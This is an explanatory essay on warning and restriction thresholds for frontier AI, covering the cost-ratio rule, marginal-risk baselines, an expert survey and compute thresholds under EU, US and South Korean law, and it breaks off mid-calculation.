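# Warning and release thresholds for AI systems, and why institutions apply them differently

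## What a threshold on an AI system consists of, and who sets one

A threshold on an AI system is a stated level of some measured quantity at which a stated action is due. AI companies, legislatures and government agencies all set them. A company may promise not to release a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. A statute may require a developer to notify the authorities once it has used more than a certain amount of computation to train a model. Most thresholds concern frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. They are meant to guard against severe harms, such as mass-casualty weapons or attacks on computer networks.

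These institutions work largely independently, and one may restrict a system that another allows. Sometimes they disagree about how much danger to accept. But two rules can also look alike and differ in one small provision that determines the outcome. Breaking a threshold into its parts helps show how this happens.

### The five parts

A threshold has a quantity to be measured and a level that counts as too much. It also has a measuring procedure, which covers the choice of test, the number of attempts the model gets and whether the testers switch off its safeguards first. Because test results are often ambiguous, some person or body has to decide whether the model has reached the level, and an action follows from that decision.

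Rule-makers have paid more attention to some of these parts than to others. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, calls thresholds essential but lists how to determine that a model has crossed one among the questions still open.

Even the vocabulary blurs the parts together. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts for their views on 98 statements, and had to supply a glossary first. In it a "capability threshold" combines what a model can do with the safeguards that would be adequate for it. The glossary carries a warning that other people use the term for the capability alone. So two documents can name the same capability threshold when only one of them has an action built in. It is simpler to keep the two apart: the capability is the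 quantity, and the safeguards belong to the action. (A "red line", in the same glossary, is a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.)

### One model, two rules

Suppose a developer has built a model called Larch, and two agencies want to know whether it can break into a company's network without human help. Both agencies use the same simulated network, leave the testing and the verdict to the same outside laboratory, and forbid public release if the model succeeds in at least half of its trials. They differ only in their measuring procedure. The first agency counts each attempt as a trial, while the second allows up to ten attempts per trial and counts the trial as a success if any of them succeeds.

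Larch succeeds in 12% of single attempts, well short of half, so the developer may release it under the first rule. Under the second rule, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%, if the attempts are independent, so the developer may not release it.

Both agencies have sensible reasons for their rules. The first assumes a well-watched network, where one failed intrusion gives the attacker away, so it measures success on a single attempt. The second assumes a criminal who can keep trying for a few dollars a time, so it measures success over ten attempts. Both rules could accurately be described as "no release at 50 per cent", but a model needs a success rate of only 6.7% per attempt to have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.5^(1/10)). The first agency would therefore allow the release of any model between 6.7% and 50%, and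 the second would block it. The second agency would have to raise its threshold to 99.9% to match the first agency's decisions.

### Alerts and restrictions

The consequence of crossing a threshold matters as much as the number. If the second rule had required only a report to the government, Larch would have gone on sale with a warning attached, and the two agencies would hardly have seemed to be in conflict. An alert threshold triggers a warning, a report or further testing, while a restriction threshold limits training, release or access. A duty to add safeguards before release counts as a restriction, because the developer can't release the model until it has complied.

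The experts in the survey generally agreed that some thresholds should show that a system needs closer scrutiny, while others should determine whether a developer should add safeguards, pause development or deploy. They also largely agreed that a company that breaches a threshold should disclose the breach publicly and inform the main parties concerned, but they did not agree on further steps, such as restrictions on development or deployment.

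Schuett and colleagues drew their sample mostly from the OECD's network of AI policy experts and added some outside researchers. Fewer than half of the 379 people they invited took part. They did not ask whether thresholds are a suitable tool, though some participants volunteered their doubts.

### Four quantities

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It is easy to measure, and developers can estimate it before training starts, but it is only a proxy for danger. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that better data, new model architectures and more efficient algorithms can all increase a model's abilities without more compute. Frontier Model Forum points out that a compute threshold can miss small dangerous models and flag more large harmless ones than evaluators can handle. Both therefore recommend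 using compute as an initial filter, which makes it a better basis for alerts than for restrictions.

Capability is what a model can do, and testers usually judge it by setting the model tasks. It is closer to the actual hazard than compute and easier to measure than risk, but testing the model alone can miss how people will use it after release. Developers mostly set their thresholds on capability, and their tests tend to cover one field at a time, such as biology or hacking. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes basing shared standards on a far more general measure, perplexity, which scores how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI would use it alongside other evaluations, which seems wise because a perplexity score would not reveal whether a model can help with a pathogen. Two companies can also compare scores only if they test on the same text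 in the same way.

Estimated risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. It is the most direct measure of what people care about, but at present the hardest to obtain. The US Federal Aviation Administration already uses it, allowing a chance of at most one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, according to OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of a discussion among AI, nuclear and aviation specialists. Frontier models lack the long accident records and well-understood ways of failing that aircraft have, and they have no single use for which to calculate a rate. Some participants in the discussion did not accept this as a reason to wait, because the nuclear industry was also young when it began to discuss thresholds.

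The remaining quantity is harm that has occurred. Measuring it requires no forecast, but the threshold is crossed only after someone has been harmed. Governments reduce this weakness by also counting near misses. In October 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that British ministers intended to amend a cyber security bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Developers also use "outcome-based" thresholds, which start from an intolerable outcome. Evaluators test whether a model could uniquely enable a scenario leading to that outcome, so despite the name, these thresholds can be crossed before any harm occurs.

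### What the companies promised in Seoul

A few developers had published thresholds before May 2024. That month, around a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, had pledged to do the same. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text of the pledge. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a policy that links thresholds to safeguards, before the next summit in France. The framework would set out the thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable".

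The threshold applies to the risk that remains after mitigation, so a company can build a dangerous model without breaching its pledge if its safeguards bring that risk back under the threshold. If no safeguards can do that, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.

The other four parts are much looser. The company chooses the quantity, which may be model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the deployment setting or any other relevant factor. It sets the level with input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", and has to explain how it did so. The pledge includes little on the measuring procedure beyond a statement that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. The company also makes that assessment, taking account of outside evaluations where it considers them appropriate. The pledge is voluntary,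 and the company may revise its approach later if it publishes its reasons.

This looseness is defensible because in 2024 nobody knew how to measure most of these things, and a uniform rule might have fixed a bad test in place for years. But it also let sixteen companies satisfy the wording of the pledge with sixteen thresholds that no outsider could compare. Some companies did not publish a threshold at all. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies in December 2025. Six of the original sixteen are missing from the list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

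The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that the governments of 27 nations also agreed at the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds, including for when a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without safeguards.

### Who may do what

A developer has more power than anyone else, though only over its own models. It can halt a training run, keep a model for internal use or sell it only to vetted customers, all without anyone's permission. It also has the most to lose by doing so. The experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed worried that companies would underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. OpenAI complains that when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage, it did not know whether other laboratories held themselves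 to comparable standards.

Public testing institutes can examine many companies' models but cannot hold back any of them. Britain's AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the science ministry, was founded in November 2023. It has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and relies on developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

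In the autumn of 2026 that goodwill turned out to depend on the US government as well. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. The institute wrote that, according to Anthropic, nobody outside the US had access to the company's Mythos 5.1. In October the AI minister confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and ministers never confirmed that it had lost access more widely. A threshold that relies on such an institute for its measuring procedure can fail if the institute doesn't receive the model.

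The institute can raise an alarm. On 30 November 2026 it published a letter to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. The letter's central judgement, quoted in the Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, is that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The institute's directors described this judgement as highly uncertain. It concerns a trend, and the quoted passages do not tie it to a model crossing any stated level. The letter did not trigger a restriction. Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI and, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

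The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce, and has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. Slides by NIST (2025) describe the plan to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the autumn of 2026, after an executive order adopted "super intelligence" as the term for artificial intelligence, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

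The centre's work has changed less than its name. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and developers frequently supplied models with safeguards reduced or removed. The centre's current tasks, listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, but the list does not include a power to block a release.

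Legislatures and the regulators they empower can compel companies to comply with a threshold. A legislature can write a threshold into law, as the European Union did with a compute figure in its AI Act, and attach penalties to it. A regulator applies the law to particular companies and can demand information that a testing institute has to ask for. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, a paper from the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, argues against giving Britain's AI Security Institute regulatory powers because it would lose its standing as a trusted and independent technical body.

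The same think tank would keep thresholds largely out of primary legislation and let expert authorities set them, because AI changes faster than parliaments can amend statutes. This argument is hard to dispute for the measuring procedure, but it is less convincing for the level. Participants in the discussion that the OECD reported observed that setting a threshold means deciding how safe is safe enough, and that a precise probability can hide how far this is a value judgement. An agency can measure how often a model breaks into a network, but a legislature has better standing to decide how often is too often, even if it leaves the test to others.

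## How the level is chosen: tolerated harm, false alarms and missed dangers

Whoever sets a threshold will sometimes misjudge a model. An agency can restrict a safe model, which costs the developer money and keeps a useful product from the public, or it can let a dangerous one through. A stricter threshold leads to more false alarms and fewer missed dangers, so the right level depends on how much worse it is to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm.

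### The cost-ratio rule

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, given all the evidence so far. Let F be the cost of restricting a model that is in fact safe, and M the cost of failing to restrict one that is dangerous. An agency that restricts the model makes a mistake only if the model is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it does nothing, its expected cost is pM. Restriction is the cheaper choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

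p > F / (F + M)

An agency that thinks a missed danger is nine times as bad as a needless restriction should restrict a model once the probability of danger passes 10%. If it thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold should be 50%. The threshold depends only on the ratio, so an agency that doubles its estimate of how bad each mistake is should keep the same threshold.

The rule comes from medicine, where doctors often have to decide on treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces it to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. This is the same formula, with B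 in place of M and H in place of F.

M is a net figure because it measures only the difference that a restriction makes when a model is dangerous, just as the benefit of treatment is the difference it makes to a sick patient. This may be much less than the total damage the model could do. If a restriction would prevent only half of the harm, M halves and the 10% threshold in the example rises to about 18%.

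Any threshold implies a ratio between F and M, even if nobody knows either value. An agency that restricts models at a 20% probability of danger is treating a missed danger as four times as bad as a needless restriction, whether or not anyone there has thought about it in those terms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that cost-benefit analysis suits safety-critical decisions poorly when uncertainty is high, and that it works poorly for harms nobody can quantify. That is a good reason not to trust a threshold calculated to two decimal places. The rule is probably most useful for finding out what an existing threshold assumes.

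### One test result, two correct decisions

Suppose 5% of new models are dangerous in some specified way. Evaluators have a test that detects 80% of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 40% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous, and the test flags 40 of them. It also flags 380 of the 950 safe models. Of the 420 flagged models, therefore, 40 are dangerous, or about 9.5%.

A biosecurity agency considers a missed danger 99 times as bad as a needless restriction (M = 99F), so its threshold is 1% and it restricts the flagged model. A trade ministry considers it four times as bad (M = 4F), so its threshold is 20% and it allows the release. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence. Restricting all 420 flagged models would stop 40 dangerous ones and needlessly restrict the other 380. By the ministry's ratio, this would cause 380F of harm to prevent 160F, whereas by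 the agency's ratio it would prevent 3,960F.

The test result did not change either decision. Of the 580 models that pass the test, 10 (1.7%) are dangerous. That rate is still above the biosecurity agency's threshold, so the agency would have restricted the model even if it had passed, and the ministry would have released it either way. The test is useful only to an institution whose threshold lies between 1.7% and 9.5%.

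A better test could lead the two institutions to make the same decisions without either changing its values. If the test caught 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flagged only 5% of safe ones, a flagged model would have a 49% chance of being dangerous, and an unflagged model would have about a 0.6% chance. Both institutions would then restrict the flagged models and release the rest. An apparent disagreement about how much danger to accept can therefore result partly from poor measurement.

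The 5% starting figure matters just as much and is harder to check. If the biosecurity agency had believed that only 0.5% of new models were dangerous, a positive result on the original test would have raised the estimated probability that the model was dangerous to just under 1%, and the agency would have allowed the release. Two agencies with the same values and test results can disagree because they started from different guesses.

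### Why a warning should come before a restriction

Each action has its own costs and so its own threshold. Suppose that holding back a safe model for a few months costs $100 million, while holding back a dangerous one prevents $1.9 billion of harm. The threshold for that restriction is 100/(100 + 1,900), or 5%. A confidential report to the government might cost $1 million in staff time and prevent a tenth as much harm, $190 million, because officials may not act on it in time. Its threshold is 1/(1 + 190), or about 0.5%. The report should be made at about a tenth of the probability that would justify the restriction, because it costs a hundredth as much and prevents a tenth as much harm.

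Being able to issue a warning also raises the restriction threshold slightly, because the agency then has to judge a restriction by what it adds to the warning. Here a restriction would prevent a further $1.71 billion of harm at an extra cost of $99 million, so the threshold rises from 5% to about 5.5%. If officials responded so well that the warning alone prevented half of the harm, the threshold would rise to 9.4%. An agency with a good alert system can therefore be a little more lenient about releases.

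Doctors similarly investigate further while a diagnosis is uncertain. *Determinants of referral for suspected coronary artery disease* uses the term "therapeutic threshold" for the point at which a disease is so probable that doctors should stop testing and start treatment.

This reasoning assumes that someone acts on the warnings. The hypothetical test in the previous example would produce more than nine false alarms for every true one, and officials who receive hundreds of false alarms may stop reading the warnings. A warning then has almost no benefit and is not worth sending, however likely the danger is.

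### From tolerated harm to a capability threshold

The cost-ratio rule treats a model as either dangerous or safe, but harms vary in severity. A risk threshold accounts for this by limiting likelihood and severity together. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a given period, which is the sum of each possible outcome's probability multiplied by the harm it would do. It would then set a "risk budget", an acceptable limit for each component that contributes to the total. Under this definition, a model's level of risk depends on the conditions in which people use it.

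Other industries often use two levels. Ziosi and colleagues report that in the UK's nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between such levels, regulators commonly expect operators to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggest how AI companies could use risk thresholds before they can estimate risks well. (Their paper, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, has the same title as the OECD's account of its discussion.) They recommend that a company first state how much risk would be too much. For example, it might say that a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. The company should then use this risk threshold to help set capability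 thresholds, and rely mainly on those when deciding what to do with a particular model.

Suppose a company will tolerate an increase of one percentage point in the yearly chance of a major attack on a power grid. Its analysts estimate that a model able to find weaknesses in grid software would add half a point, and that a model able to carry out the whole attack unaided would add three. The company therefore sets its capability threshold between those two abilities. When a new model is ready, the evaluators only have to test what it can do, which is much easier than predicting how many blackouts it will cause.

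The argument for this arrangement is that capabilities are easier to measure than risks, but a capability threshold can be hard to justify without a risk threshold to base it on. Ziosi and colleagues note that capability thresholds often neglect outside factors such as the range of attackers, and that safeguards are harder to calibrate when they are not tied to a concrete harm.

But the company still needs the unreliable risk estimates to set the threshold, even though it no longer uses them to decide on each release. If the true figure for the first grid model is two points instead of half a point, the company will keep passing dangerous models even if its test is accurate. This is a serious weakness, but the arrangement still seems better than estimating the risk afresh for each release. The company makes its estimates before it has a finished product to sell, and outsiders can criticise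 them in advance if it publishes them. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung would give risk thresholds a more direct role if the estimates improved, and they think regulators should ultimately set those thresholds.

Companies have made little progress even on the first step. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every provider it assessed below 25% on defining its risk tolerance in terms outsiders could verify.

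### What the experts would accept

In the OECD survey, a larger group responded to many of these ideas. The survey was not fully independent of the three-step proposal. Jonas Schuett is an author of both, and a survey partner drafted the proposal as one of two accompanying policy papers.

Schuett and colleagues ran the survey in September and October 2024. Participants rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) or answered "I don't know". Every question was optional, and the number of answers fell from about 160 on the first question to about 113 on the last. A separate public consultation had six open questions and 45 participants, at least three of whom had also taken the survey.

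| Statement in the survey (paraphrased) | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |
| A company should examine a system further before deployment if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions | 1.22 |
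| A company should pause if a system exceeds a capability threshold and adequate safeguards are impossible | 0.83 |
| Risk thresholds should help to set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment | 0.00 |
| There should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

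Support for acting on a risk threshold fell sharply as the action became more burdensome, from 1.49 for further examination to zero for a strict rule. This roughly matches the cost-ratio rule, although the survey attributes the lack of support for a strict rule mainly to unreliable risk estimates. Participants were firmer about red lines, where no safeguard is enough, with a mean score of 1.27 for pausing development and deployment after a model crosses one.

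They gave much less guidance on how to justify a level. They gave lukewarm support to expert opinion (0.63), thresholds from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59), and were neutral (−0.02) about using the risks people already accept in everyday activities such as driving. They also did not settle on how many levels there should be. They supported one threshold above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) and another below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91), but were neutral (0.02) on the statement that there should be two.

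Participants disagreed most about training compute. They were close to neutral on whether compute thresholds should exist (0.28), but they agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20). In the consultation, 26 of the 45 participants wanted compute thresholds to complement other types of threshold, three thought they were sufficient alone, and four strongly opposed them.

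Respondents from the private sector often disagreed with the others. On average, they slightly opposed separate thresholds for models with freely available weights (−0.417), while the others favoured them (0.515). They were also neutral on the second of the three steps, basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.083), which the others supported (0.697). Only about a fifth of the participants who named their sector worked in private companies, perhaps 25 people, so these gaps are suggestive at best. But if companies are unenthusiastic about the second step, few may adopt the proposal voluntarily.

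Participants also rejected letting governments alone set thresholds (−0.42), though much less strongly than they rejected leaving this to companies. They preferred panels that included governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). They were neutral (−0.03) about governments setting outer limits and companies setting their own thresholds within them.

### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

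In the cost-ratio rule, M depends on how much harm a restriction would prevent. If criminals can already get equally good help from another model, restricting one more model prevents very little harm, however capable it is. This is the main reason for measuring marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a chosen baseline. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to models that anyone can download, treating the added risk as minimal if a model only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and widely available.

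*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers the marginal-risk approach sensible in general and says marginal risk is also generally easier to measure than total risk. Researchers can compare how well one group does at a task with a model and another does with only a search engine, without knowing how many terrorists there are in the world.

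The comparison can also cover a whole chain of events. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for attacks such as ransomware against small businesses. It estimates the risk first assuming that attackers make no significant use of AI, and then assuming that every attacker in the scenario makes full use of it. The difference is the marginal risk. This method is harder to apply to the risk of people losing control of an AI system, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes has no comparable baseline because it doesn't exist without AI.

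Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung prefer marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but they insist on measuring the increase in absolute terms. They note that a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would be far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

Much then depends on the baseline. GovAI lists several in use or under discussion, including human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date and the company's previous model. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, divide baselines into "pre-AI", which assume only technology roughly like that of 2023, and "post-AI", which include the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers did not consistently specify which one they used.

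A post-AI baseline moves with every release. Suppose there are 100 serious cyberattacks a year and a regulator allows any model that would raise the current number by no more than 5%. If each model adds the full 5%, the number reaches 105 after the first model, just over 110 after the second, about 163 after the tenth and more than 200 after the fifteenth. Every model complies, so the rule triggers no warning even though attacks have doubled. With a baseline fixed at the original 100, the second model would have exceeded the limit.

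Measuring the increase in absolute terms slows this growth but doesn't stop it. If each model may add five attacks to a starting level of 100, the total after ten models is 150. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* also warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in overall risk, and it particularly opposes judging each open-weight release against the previous one. Ziosi and colleagues call the pattern a "boiling frog" dynamic.

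European transport regulators have long compared new systems with existing ones without running into this problem. Under the GAMAB principle, from the French for "globally at least as good", a new system may pose no more risk than the existing state of the art. Repeated comparisons of this kind cannot raise the risk, whereas a marginal-risk threshold for AI usually tolerates some increase. A new train also tends to replace an old one, while an old AI model may stay in use, especially if people have downloaded it.

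GovAI found that some companies' safety frameworks let them lower their safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung worry about also counting models that competitors are only expected to release. They worry that the threshold itself would then create competitive pressure, because each company could behave recklessly partly on the grounds that the others will.

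A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, objects to the concept of marginal risk as a way of justifying unacceptable risks. It argues that since there are only three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. But it can be much lower than that, because a developer's marginal risk shrinks as the risk from the others grows. If three developers each had an independent 80% chance of causing the same catastrophe, the total chance would be 99.2%. Any two of them would already produce a 96% chance, so each could truthfully claim to add only 3.2 percentage points.

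Regulators still need a baseline. A regulator that ignored the alternatives would block some models without protecting anybody, and it could not distinguish them from models that give attackers something new. But one baseline has to serve two purposes. A current baseline is right for deciding whether to restrict a particular model, because it shows what the restriction would achieve, but only a baseline with a fixed date can show that the total has become too high.

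An institution could use the fixed baseline for alerts and the current one for restrictions. In the cyberattack example, the second model would trigger an alert even if holding back that model alone would make little difference. The alert would have to go to a body that can act on several developers at once, because most of the increase would come from other companies' models and a single developer could do little about it.

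## Training compute as a legal trigger

Before training a model, an AI developer has to decide how much computation to use. This makes training compute attractive to lawmakers who want duties to begin well before the finished model can be tested, but they disagree on the threshold. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP, while rules in the United States and South Korea use 10²⁶.

The higher figure entered American policy through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same figure that September in SB 53, a law on frontier AI. New York used it in the RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed that December on the understanding that legislators would amend the act. South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the number to a government decree, which also sets it at 10²⁶.

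| Law | Compute level | Revenue test | Main duties above the level | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | None | Notify the European Commission; assess and reduce severe risks; secure the model | From 2 August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ (10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | None | Tell the federal government about training, security and safety tests | October 2023 to January 2025 |
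| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | All developers: publish a report with each new model. Large developers: also publish a safety framework | From 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ | Over $500 million a year | Publish and follow a safety framework | From 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶ | None for the safety duties | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life | From 22 January 2026 |

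Most of these laws also require developers to report serious incidents. California counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates along with its own, so a large company cannot avoid the heavier duties by moving its laboratory into a small subsidiary. New York's original bill used a developer's spending on training, but amendments replaced this with a revenue test like California's. Federal law could still pre-empt both state laws.

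### What counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the fullest account of which compute to count. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. As a general rule, a developer counts all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used for pre-training (the long first run on a large amount of data), for any later fine-tuning, and for generating private synthetic data, even data that the developer throws away. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute used to generate all 100.

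The developer may leave out compute for safety testing, failed experiments and synthetic data that anyone can download. It may also leave out compute for training a "parent" model whose outputs it used to teach a smaller one.

SB 53's much shorter rule counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Under either law, therefore, a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting one long training process into several short ones.

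The Commission describes two ways to calculate training compute. One is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by 6, which gives a rough figure for a standard language model that uses all its parameters on every token (a short piece of text). Suppose a developer plans to train a model called Alder, with 250 billion parameters, on 20 trillion tokens. Its training compute would be about 6 × 2.5×10¹¹ × 2×10¹³ = 3×10²⁵ FLOP.

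The other method multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. The Commission's figures for Nvidia's H100 chip are a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take about 70 days to train Alder.

An estimate has to be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. This makes no difference to Alder, whose true total would lie between 2.1×10²⁵ and 3.9×10²⁵. But a developer that honestly reports 8×10²⁴ may have used 1.04×10²⁵ and be over the European level without knowing it.

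### Alder under each law

Alder's training compute is three times the EU threshold but less than a third of any of the others. Executive Order 14110 would have required a report on it only if its training data had been mainly biological sequences. Its developer would have no duties for it under SB 53, the RAISE Act or the safety provisions of the AI Basic Act, even with revenue of $2 billion a year. In the EU, the developer would have to notify the Commission and assess the model's risks.

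If Alder had used 3×10²⁶ FLOP, it would exceed every level in the table. The developer's duties in California and New York would then depend on its revenue. A start-up earning $100 million a year would still have to publish a report on the model in California, but not a safety framework, and New York's main duties would not apply to it. The EU would treat the start-up the same as a company earning $2 billion. South Korea's decree also has conditions about how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people, so compute alone would not determine whether the system is covered there.

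Another company might also modify the original Alder. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the modifier takes on a provider's duties in the EU only if it significantly changes the model. The indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Alder, a third is 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company could retrain it quite heavily without exceeding that threshold.

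### The European procedure

Alder's developer should estimate the model's training compute before pre-training begins. The Act's *Article 52*, reproduced on a European Commission page, gives a developer at most two weeks to notify the Commission after learning that a model will pass the level. The Commission could therefore learn of Alder about eight weeks before pre-training finished. The notification must state the compute to two significant figures and explain how the developer estimated it. A developer whose estimate falls below 10²⁵ must keep monitoring its compute use in case the total rises.

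According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is one "with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have such capabilities unless the developer shows otherwise.

The developer can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, but it bears the burden of proof. It might submit benchmark scores, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished, to show that Alder will fall well short of the leading models. It cannot argue that its safeguards make a highly capable model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of managing the risk, not as a ground for exemption. The duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs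 the developer. The developer must then notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

The Commission treats "the most advanced models" as a standard that changes over time, so developers of models just above 10²⁵ FLOP should find it easier to rebut the presumption as the leading models improve.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. It judges the model by criteria in an annex to the Act, which include benchmark results, the size of the training data and the number of business users. The duties begin when the Commission informs the developer of its decision. The developer can request a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the designation.

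This threshold works mainly as an alert. Passing it does not in itself stop a release, but it can lead to a restriction. The European Commission explains in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand access to a model for evaluation, require measures to reduce risk and ask a developer to withdraw the model from the market. Under the Act, it can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

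The Commission soon used these powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned safety, security and independent evaluation, and the recipients reportedly included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

### Should the European level go up or down?

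The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure without passing a new law. The Act requires it to do so when the figure no longer reflects the state of the art, for instance because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware.

In July 2025, France and Germany were pushing to raise the compute threshold and ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's 2026 priorities and gave the systemic-risk criteria a lower priority. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months and that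 the Commission had not committed to updating it.

The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect that day and postponed many of the Act's other duties, but the National Law Review notes that the duties for general-purpose models kept their original timetable.

Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If the aim is to cover only the most advanced models, the threshold has to rise as developers use more compute to train them. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities suggests this aim. But a threshold meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous capability has to fall, because developers learn to produce the same capability with less compute.

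### How the proxy drifts

Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year. After t years it takes 10²⁶/rᵗ. It reaches 10²⁵ when rᵗ = 10, which gives:

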